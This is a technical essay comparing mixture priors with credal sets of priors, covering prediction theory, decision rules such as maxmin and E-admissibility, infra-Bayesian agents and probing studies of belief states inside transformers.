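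A defender of the single prior can reply that the format is evidence. Under the latent-concept theory, the hidden quantity is the kind of document, and a list of digits is a different kind from a chat about a coin. A reasoner with one prior over documents could reasonably expect different coins in each. With this reply, the defender keeps a single prior over text but gives up the claim that the model has a single prior over coins, which a user would need to rely on.

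Inconsistent answers are harder to blame on format when the questions are about the same real events. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related outcomes of future events in politics, technology and other areas, and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. They also checked whether the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes added up to one, and whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability. If the answers break one of these rules, someone can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's own odds on which the model loses money whatever happens.

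When each question was in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Filbry and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a lasting shared representation between chats. Within one chat, the model can make each answer fit the earlier ones. The probabilities a model reports may differ from those it assigns to tokens, but these answers are direct evidence against a stable set of probabilities across prompts.

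Filbry and colleagues also tested updating when the prompt supplied the prior and every likelihood. They invented worlds with eight protein classes and six experiments, so that the answers could not be in the training data. Without a reasoning mode, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, five open models were far from the exact posterior after a few experiments. Their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments.

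The three recent models that supported reasoning calculated the posterior almost exactly when it was switched on, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In a harder version with no formula for the likelihoods, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with reasoning alone but came close to the exact posterior when it could run code. These models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior the user gives them, which is a different ability from having a prior of their own.

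## Mixture priors and credal sets as tools for prediction

A sequence model outputs one probability for each possible next symbol, so it can use a credal set only with a rule that reduces the set to a single distribution. The simplest rule is to average the priors into a mixture. If the aim is to keep expected log loss low whichever prior is right, the best possible predictor is a mixture. Other aims can favour other predictors, and updating a mixture can give very different results from updating a credal set built from the same priors.

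### How second-order probabilities collapse

Suppose a reasoner is unsure whether a coin's bias comes from a Beta(1, 2) prior, which favours tails, or a Beta(2, 1) prior, which favours heads, and gives each prior a probability of one half. These are second-order probabilities, because they apply to priors rather than to biases. The probability of any sequence of flips is then the average of its probabilities under the two priors. If θ is the probability of heads, the average of the two prior densities is ½ × 2(1 − θ) + ½ × 2θ = 1, which is the uniform prior. The reasoner therefore makes the same predictions, after any flips, as someone who starts with a single uniform prior.

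Any weighted mixture of priors likewise reduces to a single prior, even with a third level of probabilities added. A credal set containing the two Beta priors gives heads a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 2/3 on the first flip, so it does not reduce to a single prior.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard the collapse as a loss because the final prediction no longer shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. The earlier Bayesian reply, that ignorance still shows in how predictions change with new flips, applies here too. But one cannot tell from those changes whether the reasoner started from one uniform prior or from a weighted mixture of two Beta priors.

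Defenders of sets also ask where the weights come from. Even equal weights are not neutral, because what counts as equal depends on how the possibilities are described. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a uniform distribution over the length of a cube's side gives a non-uniform distribution over its volume. A theorem from information theory gives one way to choose weights that does not depend on such descriptions.

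### The redundancy–capacity theorem

A source here means any probability distribution over sequences, such as a coin with a known bias or a coin whose bias is drawn from a given prior. Each prior defines a source, so a credal set of priors defines a set of sources. The expected regret of a predictor q on a source p is the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q). A cautious forecaster wants the predictor that minimizes the largest expected regret over the set.

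Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, review the solution, which Gallager, Ryabko, and Davisson and Leon-Garcia found independently between 1976 and 1980:

smallest possible worst-case regret = largest mutual information between source and data

The mutual information is the average number of bits that the data reveal about which source produced them, if someone draws the source at random using weights w. Its largest value over all choices of w is the capacity of the set. The argument has three steps:

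1. For any fixed weights w, the predictor with the lowest average regret is the mixture with those weights. Its average regret equals the mutual information.
2. A predictor's worst-case regret is at least as large as its average regret under any weights. No predictor can therefore have a worst-case regret below the capacity.
3. Take the weights that maximize the mutual information. If some source had a regret above the average, moving weight toward it would increase the mutual information further, which is impossible. The mixture's worst-case regret therefore equals its average regret, which is the capacity.

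The maximizing weights form the least favourable prior. Merhav and Feder also give a stronger reason to consider only mixtures. For any predictor, some mixture of the sources has expected regret at least as low on every source at once.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat the problem as a game between a decision maker and Nature, which picks the source. Their version of the theorem covers many infinite sets of sources. For some of these sets, no weights reach the maximum, and the optimal predictor is only a limit of mixtures. Cannella and colleagues prove a similar result for squared error in their accident-rate problem, where a least favourable prior over priors gives the lowest worst-case regret.

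### What the least favourable prior depends on

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and a forecaster has to predict a single flip. The least favourable prior puts probability one half on each of 0.2 and 0.8 and zero on 0.5. The resulting mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its expected regret is 0.28 bits on either biased coin and zero on the fair one. The prior can leave out the fair coin because the mixture already matches it, so using this prior doesn't require believing that fair coins are impossible.

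Over ten flips, the same prior would have an expected regret of about 1.5 bits on a fair coin but less than 1 bit on either biased coin. The least favourable prior for ten flips must therefore include the fair coin. In general, the least favourable prior changes with the length of the sequence and is difficult to calculate.

The best prior also depends on which predictions are scored. For the total loss on a long series of coin flips, the Beta(½, ½) prior, known as Jeffreys' prior, is nearly optimal and adds ½ to each count. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, report that when only the prediction of the next outcome is scored, a rule that adds ¾, with adjustments for extreme counts, is nearly optimal. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) extends the regret-capacity theorem to predictions made after a batch of training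 data. The optimal predictor is again a mixture updated on the batch, but with the prior that is least favourable for this prediction task.

An ideally trained network weights each source by its share of the training data rather than by the least favourable prior. If a source makes up 10% of the data, the network's expected regret on it can be up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per sequence, while its expected regret on a source that makes up the other 90% is at most 0.15 bits. A trained mixture protects against the worst case only if the training shares happen to match the least favourable prior.

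The theorem also assumes that one of the sources in the set generates the data. It helps little if the set is so rich that its capacity grows in proportion to the sequence length, because the regret per prediction then never shrinks to zero.

### When the best predictor is not a mixture

Expected regret averages over the sequences that a source might produce. A more cautious forecaster might want a guarantee for every sequence, without assuming that any source generated it. The regret on a sequence is then the predictor's log loss minus the log loss of the source that gave the sequence the highest probability.

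The best predictor by this standard is normalized maximum likelihood, which Shtarkov derived. It takes the highest probability that any source gives to each sequence, then divides by the sum of these values so the results add up to one. For two flips of a coin with unknown bias, the highest probabilities are 1 for HH, 1 for TT, and ¼ each for HT and TH. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The regret is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, on every sequence, while the uniform prior has a higher regret of 1.58 bits on HH.

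Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, show by example that the normalized maximum likelihood predictor need not be a mixture. Three sources assign probabilities (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) to the three possible outcomes of a single observation. The highest probability any source gives each outcome is ½, so normalized maximum likelihood gives each outcome 1/3. No mixture can match this, because every source gives the middle outcome at least 3/7. Giving all three outcomes 1/3 would require weights of −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3 on the sources.

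The two standards favour different predictors here. The table gives the largest regret in bits:

| Predictor | Probabilities | Expected regret | Regret on one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of the first two sources | ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Third source alone | 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The first row has the lowest possible worst-case expected regret. Among mixtures, the second has the lowest worst-case regret on a single outcome, but normalized maximum likelihood has a lower one.

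For coins, normalized maximum likelihood is much closer to a mixture. At each sequence length they tested, Barron and colleagues found a prior without negative weights that matched it almost exactly, but the prior changes with the length. After one head, normalized maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of 0.8 if the full sequence is two flips long and 0.795 if it is three, so no single prior over biases matches it at every length.

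*Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) shows that the difference can persist in long sequences. Coin models belong to a class called exponential families. For one-parameter exponential families, a version of Jeffreys' prior with extra weight near the extremes approaches the best worst-case regret. For smooth families outside this class, no prior restricted to the original sources does so in general. These results don't favour credal sets over single distributions, because normalized maximum likelihood is itself a single distribution.

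### Nine heads in ten flips

A set and a mixture of the same priors can update very differently on surprising data. For example, suppose the priors are Beta(1, 9), which gives heads a probability of 0.1, and Beta(9, 1), which gives heads a probability of 0.9, and the coin lands heads on 9 of 10 flips.

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten flips. If each prior is updated separately, the probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + 9)/(10 + 10) = 0.5 under Beta(1, 9) and (9 + 9)/20 = 0.9 under Beta(9, 1), so the credal set gives an interval from 0.5 to 0.9. A mixture that starts with equal weight on each prior gives 0.8999, because the observed flips were about 2,700 times as probable under Beta(9, 1) as under Beta(1, 9).

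The mixture's response is clearly better if the priors describe two kinds of coin and this coin is one of them. If a factory makes equal numbers of each kind, among coins that land heads on 9 of 10 flips, the second kind outnumbers the first by about 2,700 to 1. The starting weights hardly matter, since the prediction would be 0.886 even if only 1% of the factory's coins were of the second kind.

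A larger set would not necessarily help. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) uses sets that contain every weighted average of a few priors. With the two Beta priors, such a set still gives 0.5 to 0.9, because it includes Beta(1, 9) itself. If each prior needed a weight of at least 1%, the interval would shrink to 0.886 to 0.900. The wide interval therefore depends on priors that assign almost all their probability to the first kind of coin.

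The set looks better when neither prior fits the coin. Suppose a fair coin lands heads on 6 of 10 flips. The set gives an interval of 0.35 to 0.75, which contains the true probability. The mixture favours Beta(9, 1) by 6 to 1 and predicts 0.69, with no sign that both priors fit badly. Caprio and colleagues cite protection against misspecified priors and likelihoods as one of their main reasons for using sets. They report that their method did better than an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks at predicting vehicle motion and controlling an artificial pancreas, though it takes more computation.

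A defender of mixtures would reply that the forecaster should have included a broader prior. With the uniform prior as a third, equally weighted member, the mixture predicts 0.62. But this works only if the forecaster thinks of a suitable prior. A credal set has the same weakness, since its interval reflects only the priors the forecaster included.

For a coin, the choice also matters less as data accumulate. The interval's width is 8/(n + 10) after n flips, which is 0.4 after 10 flips and about 0.008 after 1,000.

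### Turning an updated set into a forecast

A forecaster with the interval of 0.5 to 0.9 may still have to name one probability. The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule after 9 heads in 10 flips | Prediction for heads |
|---|---|
| Update the equal mixture | 0.8999 |
| Minimize worst-case expected regret on the next flip | 0.715 |
| Minimize worst-case expected log loss on the next flip | 0.5 |

The last rule picks the highest-entropy member of the interval. Grünwald and Dawid prove that, under very general conditions, it does so for log loss whenever the set is closed and convex. The two worst-case rules don't depend on how well each prior predicted the first ten flips.

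Before any flips, the equal mixture had the lowest worst-case expected regret over the whole sequence, because swapping heads and tails swaps the two priors. If a forecaster chose the mixture for that reason, then updated the set and applied a worst-case rule again, they would abandon their original plan. Grünwald and Dawid warn that such methods can conflict with Bayesian updating.

A compromise is to discard priors that predicted badly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the relative likelihood, which divides each hypothesis's likelihood by the highest one. A forecaster who applied this to priors and dropped any below 1% would discard Beta(1, 9) after 9 heads in 10 flips but keep it after 6 heads. The forecaster could then narrow the set to priors that fit the data without giving them initial weights, but would still have to choose the cut-off.

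Averaging has its own drawback, because a mixture can lose a feature that all its members share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two experts who both regard events X and Y as independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their equal average gives X and Y a joint probability of 5/18 instead of 1/4, so learning that Y occurred raises the probability of X from 1/2 to 5/9. This update is correct if exactly one expert is right, because Y is evidence for the expert who gave the higher probabilities. But if the average is only a compromise between opinions, it introduces a dependence that both experts reject.

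### When evidence widens the interval

Updating each prior separately can also turn a precise probability into an interval, an effect called dilation. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and, independently, a second coin about which nothing is known. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly ½, but it becomes an interval once a friend who saw both coins reports whether they landed on the same side.

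Let θ be the second coin's probability of heads. The coins match with probability ½ × θ + ½ × (1 − θ) = ½, whatever θ is. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is ½θ/½ = θ. If they do not match, it is 1 − θ. Since θ could be anything from 0 to 1, either report changes the fair coin's probability of heads from exactly ½ to the interval from 0 to 1.

Critics find this absurd, because the reasoner knows before asking that any answer will replace a precise probability with complete ignorance. It also complicates the claim that a narrow interval reflects a lot of evidence, since the interval widened when the reasoner gained information. A reasoner with a single symmetric prior over θ would keep a probability of ½.

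Defenders can reply that the report carries information the reasoner cannot interpret. A match means that the fair coin landed heads if the second coin always lands heads, and tails if the second coin always lands tails. For each value of θ, the two possible reports move the probability in opposite directions, and the results average to ½. Dilation occurs because the interval combines the results for all values of θ and hides this relationship between the two reports.

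Dilation does no harm in this example if the forecaster only has to give one number. Both worst-case rules in the earlier table give ½ for an interval of 0 to 1, the same number the forecaster would have given without the report. The width of the interval matters more when it affects whether a person accepts a bet.

### Sets too wide to learn

A vacuous set contains every prior. Like the set of Beta priors of every weight, it keeps its interval at 0 to 1 after any number of flips, because some of its priors are always strong enough to outweigh the evidence. After 9 heads in 10 flips, Beta(1, 990) still gives heads a probability just under 0.01. After 900 heads in 1,000 flips, Beta(1, 99000) also gives a probability below 0.01. Other priors in the set keep the probability near 1.

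A mixture does not have this problem unless the stubborn priors start with nearly all the weight. The uniform prior gave the 9 heads and 1 tail a probability about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as high as Beta(1, 990) did. An equal mixture of the two would therefore give heads a probability of 0.83 on the next toss, almost exactly what the uniform prior would give alone. A relative-likelihood cut-off would remove Beta(1, 990) from the credal set.

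*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes how Roger White and Aron Vallinder use this failure, which philosophers call belief inertia, to object to credal sets. Some people adopt credal sets because they think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Before any evidence is available, that view seems to require a set so wide that it prevents learning. Narrowing the set would allow learning, but the choice of which priors to exclude would not be based on evidence.

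*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) replies that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids inertia. Bradley argues that rational probabilities should avoid sure losses, respond to relevant evidence and not depend on how someone describes the problem, and that sets of priors meet these demands better than single priors. Lyon (2017) instead interprets imprecise probabilities as a model of vague belief and discusses how this bears on the inertia objection.

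With either approach, the forecaster has to restrict in advance some priors that would change very little in response to data. The forecaster can exclude them from the credal set, as the imprecise beta model does, or limit their weight in the mixture.

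## Mixture priors and credal sets as guides to choice

Two reasoners who make the same predictions can pay different prices for the same bet, because the price depends on how each one chooses under uncertainty. A credal set allows decision rules that a single prior does not.

### Ellsberg's two urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the other holds them in an unknown ratio. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 by drawing it. Most people Ellsberg asked didn't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that experiments have since confirmed this kind of preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

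No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black seems to give each color a probability below one half in the unknown urn, so the two probabilities would add up to less than one.

Suppose the prize is 100 points, a point is always worth the same to the reasoner, and the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls. A reasoner with a symmetric mixture prior, such as equal weights on 30 and 70 red balls, gives red a probability of 0.5 and values a bet on either urn at 50 points. A reasoner who uses the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and judges each bet by its worst case values a bet on the known urn at 50 points but a bet on the unknown one at only 30. This second reasoner could still forecast 0.5 for both urns, because reporting 0.5 minimizes the worst-case expected log loss.

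The low price applies only if someone else names the colour. As Ellsberg notes, a person who can choose the colour could flip a coin between red and black and win with probability one half, whatever the urn contains.

### Decision rules for credal sets

An option's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a single prior, each option has one expected utility, and the reasoner picks the option with the highest. With a credal set, an option can have a different expected utility under each prior in the set, so the reasoner needs a further rule to choose between options.

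Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, analyse the worst-case rule, which scores each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. They prove that a person follows this rule if and only if their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. One condition, which captures the appeal of the coin flip, is that randomizing between two equally good options is at least as good as choosing either. Another is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. Unless the person is indifferent between everything, their choices determine exactly one closed, convex set of priors (one that contains its limit points and all weighted averages of its members), so choices can reveal a set that forecasts would not.

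Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends a different rule. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set, and a reasoner may choose only E-admissible options. Levi's example has two possible states of the world and three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | +55 | −45 |
| Gamble B | −45 | +55 |
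| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

If state 1 has probability x, gamble A has an expected utility of 100x − 45 and gamble B has an expected utility of 55 − 100x. At least one of these is always 5 or more, so refusing is never best and is not E-admissible. Refusing is still the choice under the worst-case rule, because each gamble's expected utility can be as low as −15 when x ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Levi objects that a reasoner should not choose an option that isn't best under any permissible prior.

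A drawback of E-admissibility is that adding an option can rule out the one a reasoner would otherwise have chosen. If only gamble A and refusal are available, both are E-admissible, and a reasoner who breaks ties by the worst case refuses. The same happens with gamble B. But when both gambles are available, refusal is ruled out. A reasoner who maximizes expected utility under one prior could not choose this way, but Levi accepts the pattern as a natural result of not having a single probability.

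Both rules permit a reasoner to reject two gambles, offered one after the other, that together would have guaranteed a gain. Elga raised this problem. Levi replies that a reasoner who expects both offers should evaluate them together, and that one who is unsure about the second offer can include that uncertainty in the calculation.

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley drops the requirement that a person can rank every pair of options. Bewley's rule ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first option's expected utility is at least as high under every prior, according to *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, which derives both this rule and the worst-case rule from one set of priors. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

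The bet on the unknown urn shows how the rules differ:

| Rule | Buys the bet | Sells the bet if already held |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, symmetric mixture | Below 50 | Above 50 |
| Worst-case expected utility | Below 30 | Above 30 |
| E-admissibility | Must below 30, may up to 70 | Must above 70, may from 30 |
| Bewley's rule with inertia | Below 30 | Above 70 |

The rules also use different information about the set. The worst-case rule uses only each option's lowest expected utility, even if different options reach their lowest values under different priors. E-admissibility compares all the options under the same prior. In Levi's example, both gambles range from −15 to 25. Refusing is never best because one gamble does well exactly when the other does badly, which the ranges alone don't show. Bewley's rule likewise depends on the difference between two options under each prior.

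E-admissibility also depends on whether the set includes weighted averages. Levi's second version of the example changes the payoffs to +45 and −55, so refusing is best when x is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the set contains only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, refusing is not E-admissible. Adding their weighted averages makes it E-admissible. The worst-case rule gives the same answer whether or not the set includes these averages.

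### A mixture that supports ambiguity aversion

It would be tidy if ambiguity aversion always required a credal set and a mixture always led to ordinary expected utility. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, show that a reasoner can have one second-order distribution, with definite weights on several probability distributions, and still prefer the known urn. Their formula for the value of an option f is

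V(f) = average over π of φ(expected utility of f under π), with weights μ

Here π is one of the distributions the reasoner considers possible, μ gives the weights and φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, the weights and distributions combine into one predictive distribution, and the reasoner maximizes ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, rising less and less steeply, a loss under one distribution counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the reasoner dislikes uncertainty about which distribution is right.

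A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more ambiguity aversion. With equal weights on 30 and 70 red balls, the bet is worth 48.0 points if α is 0.01, 41.3 if α is 0.05 and 30.7 if α is 1. Klibanoff and colleagues show that their model becomes the worst-case rule in the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion, so the value approaches 30 as α grows.

Their model separates what a person believes from how much the person dislikes ambiguity. The set that Gilboa and Schmeidler infer from choices can combine the two, so it is not necessarily the set of distributions the person thinks possible. A price of 30 might come from someone who considers 30 to 70 red balls possible and looks only at the worst case, or from someone who gives equal weight to 10 and 90 red balls and is only moderately averse to ambiguity, with α at about 0.03.

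The smooth model makes the relation between prediction and choice harder to settle, because the value of a bet depends on how the reasoner divides the uncertainty into components. The earlier equal mixture of the Beta(1, 2) and Beta(2, 1) priors predicts exactly as the uniform prior does, but with α at 0.05 the division changes the price of a 100-point bet on heads:

| Components | Probability of heads | Price |
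|---|---|---|
| One component, the uniform prior | 0.5 | 50 |
| Beta(1, 2) and Beta(2, 1), equally weighted | 0.5 | 43.7 |
| Every bias from 0 to 1, uniformly weighted | 0.5 | 32.3 |

If all three reasoners update by Bayes' rule, no one could tell them apart from their forecasts, however long the record. A mixture can therefore support ambiguity aversion, but only if the reasoner can still access the components when choosing.

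### From one predictive distribution to a choice

The collapse of mixtures suggests an argument that a trained predictor cannot act on a credal set:

1. Training fixes one predictive distribution.
2. Choices depend only on that distribution.
3. A trained predictor therefore cannot act on a credal set.

The first premise fairly describes ideal training on log loss, at least for contexts that are common in training, but it isn't true of every network. Caprio and colleagues, for example, train with several combinations of prior and likelihood so that their method produces a set of predictive distributions for each new input. A user who needs one answer can take the outcome with the highest lower probability.

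The second premise is much weaker. A predictor outputs probabilities, and something else, such as a planning program or further layers of the same network, has to turn them into an action. Nothing in the predictor's training requires that step to use only the predictive distribution or to maximize expected utility.

The premise can also be read in two ways. On the first reading, "that distribution" means only the probabilities for the next outcome. Red has probability 0.5 in both of Ellsberg's urns, so any rule that uses only this number must value a bet on red the same in both. The conclusion then follows, but the premise excludes any planner that looks further ahead.

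If the phrase covers whole sequences of outcomes, the urns differ. After someone draws a red ball and puts it back, the probability of red on the next draw stays at 0.5 for the known urn but rises to 0.58 for the unknown urn under the mixture of 30 and 70 red balls. A planner could query the predictor about such hypothetical draws, detect that the unknown urn's composition is uncertain and offer less for the bet on that urn.

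For a coin, the planner could go further by recovering the prior over biases from simulated continuations, as Aswadi and colleagues did, and applying a concave φ to the recovered biases. With a uniform prior and α = 0.05, it would value a 100-point bet on heads at 32.3. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the value would be 16.7, close to the ordinary expected value of 17.6, because the flips have removed most of the uncertainty about the bias. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, use the smooth model to study this kind of case, in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true distribution.

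However, simulation cannot separate the two Beta priors, so a planner that treats them as components needs a source for them other than the predictions. A designer could supply them, or the network might represent them separately.

The only part of the argument that still holds is the earlier point that predictions alone cannot reveal a credal set. A system's choices would be better evidence. If it gave red a probability of 0.5 in both urns but consistently paid more for a bet on the known urn, its choices would not maximize expected utility under that probability.

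Such choices could still come from either a credal set or a smooth reasoner with a mixture, but further draws could help tell the two apart. After three red draws with replacement, the smooth reasoner with α at 0.05 would raise the price it would pay for a bet on red from 41.3 to 62.3, while a worst-case reasoner who updates each prior separately would still pay 30.

### Agents that plan on sets

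Some agents use sets by design. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built reinforcement learning agents (agents trained through rewards) based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that combines ordinary probabilities with sets of possibilities to which the agent assigns no weights. These agents choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

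Each member of an agent's set consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale factor λ and an offset b. It assigns a reward function f the value λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b, and the agent evaluates f by the lowest such value in the set. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the reward expected from them to the offset instead of discarding it. This is meant to keep later choices consistent with the original plan.

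In four two-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of random reward, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when the set had a single member and all uncertainty was ordinary probability. Aryal and colleagues then tested an environment where the reward probabilities could change at every step, from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, was lower than that of Bayesian agents whose priors put all their probability on one corner of the allowed range. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the advantage depends on the Bayesian agent's prior.

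They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy tested. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the result is more about environments that react to an agent's policy than about uncertainty over probabilities.

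A third environment allowed the agent to learn. One arm paid 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a chance of costing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for the arms but assigned none to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward:

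| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The set protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but lost the agent many points in mostly safe worlds. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such choices. Aryal and colleagues report results only for Bayesian priors of 99% and 1%. A Bayesian with an even prior might also have avoided the trap, since the possible loss of 1,000 points far exceeds the gain from the better arm.

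In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent got the same results as the Bayesian with the correct prior, so one could not tell from these results alone which agent planned using a set. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which actions don't change the state of the environment. Its designers specified the sets and gave them directly to the planner, so the agents never had to recover a set from a single predictive distribution.

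## Where a trained network might hold a set of priors

A designer can give an agent a set of priors, as Aryal and colleagues did. A network trained only to predict might also come to hold such a set, but this claim needs a criterion that distinguishes a set of priors from a mixture prior and from plain inconsistency.

A system holds a set of priors if it represents several distributions over the same quantity separately, updates each on evidence, and uses them in its output without averaging them by fixed or posterior weights. After 5 heads in 32 flips, a system with the uniform and two-point priors would have two predictions for heads, 0.176 and 0.2. It could report both, or refuse a bet that only one of them favours. If it weighted the two by how well each prior had predicted the flips, it would output 0.193, as a reasoner with a mixture prior would. If it used fixed equal weights, it would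 output 0.188. In both cases, the output alone would not show that the system had two priors.

Separate representation is harder to establish than it seems. In the imprecise beta model with total weight 2, each prior's prediction is

(h + a)/(n + 2) = h/(n + 2) + a × 1/(n + 2)

If a network stored only the two numbers h/(n + 2) and 1/(n + 2), a researcher could calculate the prediction of every prior in the set from them, even if the network only ever used a = 1. To show that the network holds the other priors, the researcher would have to change one prior's prediction inside the network without changing the rest, and see the output change.

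### Posteriors inside the network

The most detailed evidence of distributions inside networks comes from hidden Markov models, in which an observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the hidden state. One such model, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state has its own most likely token, which it emits with probability 0.85. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees A gives the state that usually emits A a probability of 0.85. A second A raises this to 0.97. If the second token is B instead, the probability drops to 0.36, and the state that usually emits B becomes the most probable at 0.59.

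Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this posterior over hidden states the belief state. They trained a small transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts the belief state from the network's activations. The possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the probe recovered that fractal from the activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared on inputs not used to fit the probe. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

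In a second process, many of the 36 possible belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations correlated much more strongly with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that matters only for later tokens.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to the Mess3 network and changed its activations along the directions that an ordinary regression had picked out. The output barely moved. The weight that a regression gives to each principal direction of the activations explains why:

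weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

Here n is the number of samples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. With a suitable penalty, the probe's error in reading the belief state was about 40 times larger, but changing the activations along its directions moved the predictions mostly as the theory requires. The network does seem to use a belief state, though along different directions from those the best-fitting probe identified.

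Researchers partly understand how a transformer computes a belief state. Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, whereas attention processes them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in one-layer transformers treats each token as an independent correction to the starting probabilities and adds up the corrections. For two A's in the example above, their formula gives the first state 0.33 + 0.52 + 0.44 = 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. The feed-forward layer then turns such sums into a close match for the true belief states.

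Large language models may do something similar with processes that appear only in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state at the last ten positions, the language models' predictions moved toward those implied by the new state. Substituting a randomly chosen belief state had no such effect. Since a belief state also determines the next-token prediction, the intervention may have worked partly by changing a stored prediction.

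On a rival account, the models rely mostly on recent tokens. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 language models with several standard algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm matched the language models throughout. Some of the information their probes found in early layers did not affect later computation.

Even if the belief-state account is entirely right, it describes a single distribution. Each hidden state implies its own prediction, and the network averages these predictions, weighted by the states' posterior probabilities. After one A, the next token is A with probability 0.77 × 0.85 + 0.23 × 0.075 = 0.67, where 0.77 is the chance that the process will be in the first state at the next step. To hold a set of priors, the network would need at least two belief states for the same context, for example from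 two starting distributions, and its output would have to depend on both. The probes in these studies test for one belief state that the researchers calculated in advance, so they would not reveal a second.

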